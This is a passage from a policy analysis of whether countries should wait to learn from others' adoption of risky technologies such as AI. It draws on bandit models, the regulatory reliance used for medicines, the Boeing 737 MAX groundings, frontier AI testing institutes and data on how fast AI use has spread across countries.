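In the game, one year of use settles the question. Evidence usually builds up more gradually, and economists represent this with a slot machine, or "bandit", that has two levers. One lever has a known payout and the other may be better or worse. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, modelled several players who have the same machine and can watch one another. They found that a free-rider effect makes each player try the uncertain lever less, because it can learn from the others' results. An opposing encouragement effect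 makes each player try it more, because good results may persuade the others to join in and produce further results sooner. A government might likewise start early to draw in neighbours whose experience it can use later. Overall, the free-rider effect is stronger.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the problem so that they could solve it exactly. One of their examples is a group of health authorities, each deciding how many patients should get a new drug. The safe lever pays s per unit of time. The risky lever, if it is good, pays out at random moments and averages g, which is more than s. If it is bad, it never pays. A single payout therefore proves to everyone that the lever is good, and until one comes the players grow steadily more pessimistic. If N players cooperate, they should give up when the probability that the lever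 is good falls to

p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where μ is the rate at which players discount the future, divided by the rate at which a good lever pays out. A larger N makes p* smaller, because each trial informs more people and is worth continuing for longer. But players who look only after themselves stop at the p* for N = 1, as if they were alone. This is true of every equilibrium in which they swap the roles of pioneer and free rider a limited number of times. They do learn faster if they share the burden more evenly.

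The encouragement effect disappears in this model because only a success could bring the other players back to experimenting, and a player who has had a success no longer needs their results.

Later researchers have looked for ways around the problem. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) examines the threat that everyone will stop experimenting if one player shirks. When a single success settles the question, this threat cannot keep players experimenting past the point where a lone player would stop, for much the same reason. According to *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023), players can reach the efficient amount of experimentation if each one's payoff also depends on the others' results.

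Incident evidence, however, is news of failure, and *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) reverses the model to study it. Players learn about the risky option from its breakdowns. One example is lithium-ion batteries, which Airbus dropped from its A350 after they were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. The encouragement effect returns in this version because every month without a breakdown makes all the players a little more confident, so a pioneer can hope that others will soon join in and add their experience to its own. Players therefore try the technology at odds that would deter a lone player, but they still experiment less than would be best for the group. In the equilibria where players take different roles, one who leaves the least promising trials to another can even end up worse off than the one who runs them.

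### What people did in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people in Sydney play Keller and colleagues' game in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 a second. The risky option had an even chance of being good, and a good one paid 2,500 about once every 100 seconds. Games lasted two minutes on average. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so members could learn from each other. In the rest, the computer decided separately for each member, so they could learn nothing from a partner's results.

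With these numbers, a lone player should give up when the chance that the risky option is good falls to 23%, and a cooperating pair should carry on until it falls to 16%. (Hoelzemann and Klein print 10% for the pair, which does not follow from the formula they quote.) At beliefs a little above 23%, where the theory predicts that somebody will free ride, members of pairs who could learn from each other chose the risky option 51% of the time, compared with 78% for players who could learn only from their own results. The figures for groups of three were almost the same.

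Before the first success, one member of a pair was experimenting alone 63% of the time when results were useful to both, compared with 20% when they were not. Players who could learn from partners still earned more, with 1,235 against 1,031 in pairs and 1,420 against 981 in groups of three. The difference for pairs could be chance. Free riding reduced experimentation but did not cancel the benefit of sharing results.

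Players with informative partners also held back early in the game, when the risky option was so promising that even a selfish player should have chosen it. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these players were trying to free ride and misjudged when it would pay. In pairs, the partners' presence made a larger difference where the theory predicts free riding than it did early on. In groups of three, the difference was not significantly larger, so the evidence of deliberate free riding is weaker.

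A government that adopts first risks its citizens' lives and its ministers' jobs, so it may be more tempted to wait than a student playing for a few dollars, but firms also press it to start. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, asks who will act first when doing so reveals the truth to everyone. When the players are about equally well informed, they grow more pessimistic as they watch one another hesitate, and too few of them invest. When some know much more than others, the well informed may wait until the poorly informed invest, sometimes in a project that nobody should have tried. Thalidomide fits the second pattern, since West Germany adopted the drug first while the FDA waited for better evidence.

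### Does use or time reveal the harms of AI?

Economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether a government should slow adoption in order to learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. In the model, the government should therefore let the technology spread gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as years pass without one.

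In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a disaster initially has a 20% chance of ever happening. If one is going to happen, the average wait is 20 years, so the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when the technology adds more to growth because misuse would also do more damage. Firms bear only part of that damage, so they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

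*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so waiting reveals nothing if nobody adopts it.

In the game, a single year of use is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a government that looked only one year ahead would refuse the technology. But that year also reveals whether to continue, so the second year is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the two years together are worth 5. By the same arithmetic, a government should adopt if the chance of harm is below 40%, compared with 25% without the learning. (The formula for this limit in Gans's draft has a sign error, and 40% follows from his payoffs.) The argument is strongest when the government can withdraw the technology.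 If it can't, an optimistic government should slow down to learn, and a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence accumulates over time at the same rate however many people use the technology, while Gans assumes that it comes only from use. Medicines show that both time and use can matter. The cancers caused by diethylstilboestrol would not have appeared much sooner if more people had been prescribed the drug, but rare reactions come to light only after wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption mostly a simplification and acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

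Neither model contains a second country. Adding one partly reconciles them, because a latecomer can learn by waiting what a pioneer learns by use. Gans notes in his conclusion that governments can learn from adoption elsewhere and will tend to supply too little of this learning to each other. On his assumption, a late-adopting state can learn by waiting only while another country is using the technology and watching the results. It also has to try the technology at home to find any harms that depend on local conditions, such as a language that few people speak elsewhere. If Acemoglu and Lensman are right, a late-adopting state can learn by waiting whatever other countries do, and it should first open the sectors where mistakes would do little damage and could be reversed. It would not be free riding, because the evidence would not have come from anyone's use.

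Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot later scale down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm than the public does. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping the scale the firm may reach in each period and moving the cap as evidence arrives. The cap works whatever the firm knows privately and however little it cares about the harm, because a firm that goes slower than the cap does so for reasons that also benefit the public. Among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later.

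Under such a cap, a late-adopting state would start small and let use grow as evidence came in from abroad and from its own users, without a fixed timetable. But the cap would control only domestic use. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator, which can halt the technology altogether, a small state cannot stop a foreign company from scaling up elsewhere. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be and who should enforce them.

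### When waiting does damage

A state that only reads published evidence takes nothing from anyone. The pioneer would have run the same risk if no one else had read its results, and in the game it scores only 2 points less than the country that waits, because it has the technology for a year longer. The arrangement may still be unfair if the same populations always take the risk, and a latecomer can help correct that by contributing money or tests. Regulatory reliance is no worse in principle than reading the evidence behind another regulator's verdict. Waiting does harm when it, or the prospect of it, leaves the world with less evidence or more risk than it would otherwise have had.

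Even when a pioneer adopts, monitoring may not get funded. The game assumed that news of any harm would reach the country that waited. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, waiting is worth 58.5 instead of 63. Waiting is better than going first only when the chance is above 7/9, or about 78%. Suppose a register of injuries costs 12 and would save the pioneer 5 and the latecomer 9. Neither would pay for it alone, though together they would gain 2. The latecomer has no users to observe, so it can't keep the register itself and would have to help pay for the pioneer's.

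Few governments outside the leading powers have yet made AI monitoring compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules on risk assessment, evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting. Only the European Union has binding, economy-wide law in all four areas. Japan and Kenya cover all four without any binding law, Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing. A country can reasonably decide that it is too small to monitor AI alone. If most of them decide this and none contributes elsewhere, they will depend on a few governments and on the companies.

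Concealment harms the countries that wait more directly. If the pioneer hides the harm, the latecomer adopts a year late without having learned about it and gets 54, which is 7 less than if it had gone first. Governments that expect concealment will stop waiting, so more people will run the risk at the same time. Companies, including AI developers, have an obvious reason to hide harm if they fear losing sales.

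Secrecy can also make a technology look better than it is. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who keeps using the risky option appears to have succeeded, and may keep using it partly to give that impression and so encourage the other to go on experimenting. The players always experiment more than they would if results were public. In equilibria where neither randomises, they experiment at least as much as is best for the pair, and up to twice as much. Failure in this model is only a lack of success and injures nobody, so the model is a loose guide to accidents. But Merrell relied on the same impression when it pointed the FDA to thalidomide's wide use abroad.

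*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models districts that try out policies and can copy one another. All of them would gain if their policies converged, since each could then learn from the rest. Left to themselves, they choose policies that their neighbours will find less useful, to discourage free riding. In this model, the expectation of free riding reduces the useful evidence even before any free riding occurs.

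A lax state that attracts risky firms is a different case, because it goes first and its own people are exposed, but the harm may also reach other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems developed in one country are often used in others, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that weakly regulated countries may inadvertently become sources of harm that spreads abroad. Suppose that a harmful technology would do 500 units of damage in its first year. The two countries together should refuse it, because their combined expected gain would be 70 + 63 − 150 = −17 even if one of them waited. But if 300 of the 500 fell on the other country, the lax one could expect to gain 10 by adopting, while the other could expect to lose 27 even though it had waited.

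It is uncertain how many firms would move to escape regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with little oversight, and disputes the wider claim that safety rules slow developers down too much. OpenAI would rather not have such rules, so it is not a neutral source on their effects. Still, governments that believe the warning may relax their rules even if no firm would have left.

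Shared evidence could reduce that pressure. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should share methods and supporting evidence with their counterparts abroad. If governments agreed more closely on reasonable standards, firms would have less to gain by moving to countries with weaker ones. But coordination also leaves countries less room to experiment with their own rules, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Comparing West and East Germany helped expose the harm thalidomide caused only because the two countries had made different choices about the drug.

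## What happens when a country relies on another country's regulator?

Countries that accept one another's approvals get faster and often better-informed decisions, but they lose comparisons like the one between the two Germanies. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have done this for decades.

### From reading a report to accepting a verdict

In its guidance on good reliance practices (2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes reliance from recognition. An authority that relies on a foreign assessment still makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under recognition, the authority accepts the foreign decision without doing its own assessment, which usually requires a binding legal provision. Mutual recognition also requires both sides to show first that their systems are equivalent, which takes considerable time.

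If a European regulator has approved a malaria tablet and the maker applies to sell it in a small tropical country, the local regulator should at least check that the tablets are the same product, with the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process. It can also check whether the European decision applies locally, since tablets may spoil in a hotter climate and patients may have other illnesses. With more staff, it can read the European assessment and re-examine parts of the data, or split the review with other regulators and compare conclusions. WHO treats these as four levels of increasing effort and expects a check for sameness at every level.

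Regional groups differ in whether they decide for their members. A central EU approval binds the member states, while a group of southern African countries that began with Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia assesses medicines jointly and leaves the final decision to each government.

Small regulators rely on larger ones mainly because they can't employ a specialist in every kind of product. Larger ones do it too. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance because devices are becoming more complex while regulators' resources are stretched. Reliance can make approval much faster. By late 2025, 41 national regulators had joined a shared procedure for diagnostic tests, and countries had registered 38 products through it in an average of 71 days, according to a WHO update. WHO wants regulators to spend the time they save on work that nobody abroad can do for them,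 such as monitoring side effects among their own patients.

It is harder to show that reliance makes patients safer. APACMed (2026), an association of medical technology firms in Asia and the Pacific, complains that some programmes count agreements signed instead of time saved. Neither figure would measure whether patients came to less harm. Reliance at approval also does nothing about dangers that emerge later, when a small authority may have nobody to read the warnings.

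Relying authorities also need to see the evidence. WHO calls the lack of complete assessment reports a major barrier and asks the larger authorities to publish theirs. When a report is confidential, another regulator may need the manufacturer's consent to read it. The procedure that WHO (2018) set up for medicines already approved by a strict regulator lets manufacturers decide whether to allow sharing. A small authority may also rely on one that relied on a third. WHO recommends going back to the original assessment but accepts such chains, in which three approvals can rest on one examination.

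### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, most of the world depended on one regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which for decades had defined which aircraft were fit to fly (Fortune, 2019). Even close allies with their own experts usually followed its decisions.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Authorities in Europe and elsewhere accepted the certificate with limited checks of their own. The aircraft had new flight-control software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time, so a faulty sensor could force the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

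The cockpit alert was meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had designed it as standard equipment, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The company discovered the mistake in 2017 and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. Neither aircraft that crashed had a working alert, and nobody can say whether one would have saved either of them. The case still shows why WHO insists on checking for sameness. Foreign authorities had accepted a design that included the alert, and most of the aircraft Boeing delivered did not match it.

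On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the nose moved down by itself, and Boeing began work on a fix. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate became public only a year later. Chinese officials had meanwhile sent safety questions to Boeing and the FAA, and complained to the South China Morning Post about months of equivocation.

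Ethiopian Airlines took delivery of another 737 MAX in mid-November 2018. It crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. News of the first accident had reached Ethiopia before the delivery, so there was a learning window of a kind. But the Ethiopians most needed to know how likely the accident was to happen again, and the FAA had not released its estimate, which was the best available.

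Over the next three days, other countries stopped following the FAA.

| March 2019 | Who stopped 737 MAX flights |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 | China; Ethiopian Airlines and Cayman Airways, for their own aircraft |
| Tuesday 12 | The EU, Britain, Australia and others |
| Wednesday 13 | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Canada and others, then the United States |

The FAA at first saw "no basis" for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX but changed its mind after new evidence from the crash site (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). By then, Canada's transport minister had found that the two flights that crashed had a "similar profile" of climbs and descents (DW, *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet*, 2019). Flightradar24 (2019) logged Boeing's recommendation to suspend flights nine minutes before the FAA's statement.

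The countries that grounded the aircraft on Monday and Tuesday had good reason to. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and a mistaken grounding does much less harm than another crash. The decision also took no engineering skill, so an airline in the Cayman Islands could make it as well as the European Union could. The FAA could fairly argue that these countries knew almost nothing about the cause. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and may have had mixed motives.

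The larger authorities changed how they approached certification. Nine of them joined the FAA and NASA in reviewing the original certificate. They found in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had not presented the software to the FAA as one complete system. Europe's regulator told the European Parliament that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, and its pilots flew the corrected aircraft. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and the Europeans did so ten weeks later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

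### One mistake in every country

Suppose a careful regulator misses a dangerous fault 5% of the time, and nine smaller regulators would each miss it 40% of the time. If all ten decide separately, the faulty product goes on sale in an average of 0.05 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.65 countries. If the nine accept the careful regulator's verdict, the average falls to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, but whenever that regulator misses the fault, the product goes on sale in all ten countries.

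Reliance therefore makes the nine much safer on average. But whenever the careful regulator misses a fault, the product goes on sale in all ten countries. If each country decided separately, the chance that all ten would miss a fault is about one in 76,000. The countries would disagree about almost every faulty product, and those that had approved it could ask why another had refused it.

The calculation assumes that the regulators' mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic. Regulators who read the same manufacturer's file will tend to miss the same things, though Canadian and American officials did reach different conclusions about Merrell's file. Separate reviews also produce more false alarms. If each of the ten regulators wrongly objects to a sound product 5% of the time, at least one will object to it about 40% of the time.

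Most of the protection comes from the second examination. If two careful regulators each miss 5% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given fault only once in 400 times. European regulators provided something like this second examination before they let the 737 MAX fly again. Smaller authorities could then rely on two verdicts instead of one.

### Who tests frontier AI

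No government certifies frontier AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft. A few public bodies test them, mostly by agreement with the developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had the widest access to AI models outside the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it Mythos, a model that the company withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. No other government body outside the United States received Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Developers take part voluntarily, though the government told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually follow, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

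The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government renamed the center in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would join the center's earlier partners in letting it test models before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do.

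Other countries can learn little from this work if they can't see the results. By November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Former officials said its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

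In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The US government still publishes guidance on methods. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it.

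The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under binding law. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* describes an approach that begins with specific threats, such as biological weapons, and measures how much a model would help an attacker. The EU wants several independent checks rather than the company's word, and it presses researchers to publish their methods. This account draws largely on Chris Canal, who runs a testing firm and helped shape the European and British approaches, so it may be flattering.

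Several other governments have testing institutes. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea were among the ten founding members of a network that began in 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. Britain's AISI would normally have tested the models first, but the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before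 partners saw the models. An American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies".

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but new models reached the public during that time, and countries that relied on British testing had no say in the interruption. AISI's agreements with the companies were not enough to protect its access, because the companies' home government could ask them to hold back. In July, Constantin (2026) had already reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest American models.

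### What a state without a testing body can use

WHO's four levels give a rough measure of how far a country could rely on these tests.

| Level of reliance | What a medicines regulator does | The position for frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness | Checks that the product is the one the other authority assessed | Testers often receive a version with weaker safeguards than the public one |
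| Local application | Asks whether the verdict holds for local patients and conditions | A state would have to test in its own languages and settings |
| Partial re-examination | Reads the full assessment and checks some of the data | AISI publishes some findings; CAISSI has stopped publishing its research |
| Joint work | Divides the assessment with other regulators | AISI and CAISSI have tested together; the international network discusses methods |

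Checking that the tested model is the same as the public product causes the most trouble. Testing a model without its safeguards shows how dangerous it could be if somebody got around them, but not how well they work for people in Nairobi or Lima. A government would therefore be wrong to treat the result as an assessment of the public product.

Some of what AISI produces is free for anyone to use. Its public trends report describes how the abilities of leading models are changing. In a joint assessment with CAISSI, UK AISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A small ministry could use that finding without running its own tests. The UK government says AISI's findings also help companies strengthen their safeguards, which benefits foreign users who never read its reports.

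A state with a few engineers could also run its own evaluations, because UK AISI has published an open-source framework for them. But AISI warned in July that an estimate of a model's cyber risk depends on how much computing the testers paid for, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poor country that ran the framework on a small budget might conclude that a model was harmless when a more expensive test would have shown otherwise. It would probably do better to read the British results and spend its own money testing what the British did not.

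### Are small states free riding?

Many of these countries are free riders on the definition used here, because they benefit from testing that British and American taxpayers pay for and contribute nothing to its cost. America's CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, so AISI spends roughly $80 million, or a little over a dollar for each person in Britain.

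Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, writes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the islands have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator, yet residents use the same platforms as people in London or New York. An institute with AISI's budget would cost each resident about $900 a year. At the British rate per head, the islands' fair share would be about $100,000, which might pay for one engineer.

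Money would not solve the other problems. Canal told Axios that several times, British officials he worked with had resigned at short notice to join OpenAI, and a tiny state would find it even harder to keep such staff. It would also need access to the models. Anthropic chose one foreign government body to test Mythos, and a company with customers worldwide has little reason to bargain with a market of 89,000. Deasey-Weinstein also cites a United Nations count of 118 countries that take no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

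The charge of free riding is therefore weak against a state that could not get a model to test. It is stronger against rich countries that have their own universities and engineers but choose to leave the work to Britain. The United States is open to criticism too, since CAISSI's budget is about three cents per American, though that excludes what other agencies and the companies spend on testing.

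APACMed found that some governments fear reliance will dilute their sovereignty, even though the usual frameworks leave the final decision with them. WHO says that reliance does not mean dependence. This claim is easier to accept for medicines, where a regulator can choose among several reference authorities, than for AI models that only one or two governments can test before release.

Small states have something to offer in return. Deasey-Weinstein argues that they can bring every decision-maker into one room, try out a rule and revise it within months, and so produce evidence that larger countries can use. This is an advocate's argument with no evidence so far, but it would be easy to test. Small states could also share the burden, following the example of the southern African medicines group. Several of them could jointly fund a few evaluators, ask AISI for its unpublished results as a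 group, and test models in languages that British and American testers may not cover.

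## How long are the lags in AI, and are they long enough to learn from?

A group of small states that tests AI models in its own languages can prevent harm only if the results arrive before most people there are using the models. The time available depends on the kind of adoption. In most of the world, people can open a new chatbot within days of its release. Everyday use in poorer countries trails use in richer ones by about two years, and some risky uses, such as driverless taxis, trail by more than five.

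### Access to a model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had a million users in five days and 400 million by February 2025. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in under three years, a faster spread than the smartphone's. In July 2026 Google published a study of 15 million conversations with its own AI tools, covering more than 150 countries and 140 languages (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). The between-country lag, L, was close to zero for most countries.

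American services face restrictions in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, so people there waited longer for chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free chatbot in January 2025 and published the model's weights. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. The lag was at most the 26 months between ChatGPT's release and DeepSeek's, since Chinese companies already had chatbots and some people got around the restrictions.

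A chatbot can also arrive in a country before it works well in the local language. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, the model behind the first free ChatGPT scored 16, below the fifth percentile of test-takers. In English, its exam results were around the 70th or 80th percentile. GPT-4o scored 75 on the Korean exam and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft dates GPT-4o's release to all users to April 2025, but in later figures it dates the model to August 2024. Depending on the date used, Koreans waited 21 to 29 months longer than English speakers for a chatbot that could read their language well. Korean is a well-documented language, so speakers of many others have probably waited longer.

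Open-weight models also take time to match the strongest closed models. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model four months later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a reasonable guess at how far they trail the American frontier. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see how they use it. A government therefore has about half a year to learn from a closed model's misuse before anyone can download an equivalent.

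### How many people use it

The most complete figures on everyday use come from Microsoft, which starts from Windows computers whose owners let it collect usage data. In outline, Misra and colleagues multiply three numbers:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a PC or tablet) × (mobile scaling factor)

Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar service, and that 30% of working-age people have a computer. Then 12% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the country's phone traffic equals its computer traffic, the method assumes that 12% also use AI on a phone. It treats computer use and phone use as independent, so 12% of 12%, or 1.4%, do both. The estimate is 24% minus 1.4%, or 22.6%.

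The table gives Microsoft's results for people aged 15 to 64. The figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's own publications, including *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). For April to June 2026, the regional figures come from the Thai news service RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), and the US figures come from the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North means rich industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the Global South means developing ones.

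| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | South relative to North | United States (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% | 26.3% (23rd) |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% | 28.3% (24th) |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% | 31.3% (21st) |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% | 33.0% (21st) |

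AI adoption in the South has stayed at a little over half the North's level. The North's share grew by 26% over the whole period and the South's by 24%, relative to where each started. Microsoft describes a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points.

About half of the South's shortfall in generative AI use comes from lower internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people online, roughly 31% use generative AI in the North and 23% in the South.

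The United States builds most of the leading models but ranks only 21st in their use. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. South Korea was just behind the United States in early 2025 and 7.6 points ahead by mid-2026. With older technologies, countries kept much the same order for decades.

The United States is still the most likely place for a rare harm to be noticed. It has about 70 million users by Microsoft's estimate, compared with six or seven million in the Emirates. A reaction that affects one user in a million would affect about 70 people in the United States and about six in the Emirates, where doctors might well mistake the cases for coincidence.

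### How good are the figures?

A national survey suggests that Microsoft's figure for the US is too low. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults said they used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. About three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 64 have jobs, so roughly a third of that age group used it for work. Microsoft's figure is also a third, but it is meant to cover use of any kind. If Microsoft undercounts other countries to the same degree, their ranking is unaffected, but most of them have no comparable survey to check this against.

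Several steps in Misra and colleagues' method probably make poor countries look closer to rich ones than they are. The method assumes that people with a computer and people with only a phone adopt AI at the same rate, but where few people own a computer, those who do tend to be richer and better educated. It also gives the country with the fewest computers a device share of 10%, whatever the true figure. In places where many users refuse to share data, notably parts of Europe, it mixes the local result with the world average, which lowers the figures for places with heavy use.

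Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning that data for Russia, Iran and parts of China are thin. Ethiopia, Uganda and six other African countries had too little traffic for separate estimates, so Misra and colleagues gave them one regional figure. A Ugandan health official can't use these data to find out how many patients might be asking a chatbot for advice.

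User counts are also a poor measure of how much each person uses AI. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% by August. Harms that come from heavy use, such as emotional dependence, could grow much faster than the number of users.

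### The South's usage lag

Microsoft's series begins in 2025, when AI adoption in the North was already 22.9%. Adoption in the South is now 16.2%, so we have to extend the series backwards to estimate when the North was at that level.

The North gained 5.9 points in the roughly 13 and a half months from early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, or 0.44 points a month. If it had grown at the same pace before then, it would have been at 16.2% around the end of 2023, which would make the South's usage lag 29 months.

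Microsoft also reports that American use grew by 25% between October 2024 and late 2025. If the whole North grew at that rate, about 20% of its people were using AI in October 2024. If use in the North rose in a straight line from zero at ChatGPT's launch to that level, it reached 16.2% in June 2024, which gives an estimated lag of 23 months. The lag can't be much more than three and a half years, because hardly anyone used generative AI before ChatGPT.

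A lag of 23 to 29 months is 55% to 70% of ChatGPT's age. The usage lags for cars and PCs were also a little over 60% of the technology's age. The car and PC lags are between the average country and the United States, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the South's lag in AI is short mainly because the technology is young.

We can measure South Africa's lag without extrapolating. Its usage rate was 23.1% in early 2026, according to IT-Online, almost exactly the North's rate in early 2025, which puts it ten or eleven months behind.

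### Use in risky settings

Software companies let AI act on its own earlier than most other employers did. Microsoft reports that pull requests (proposed code changes) associated with AI agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Japan ranked only 48th in everyday AI use in early 2026, yet its developers uploaded 129% more code changes than a year before, compared with 78% more worldwide. Uploads are a rough sign of agent use, since people also upload code written without AI, but the increase suggests that countries slow to adopt chatbots can catch up quickly in software.

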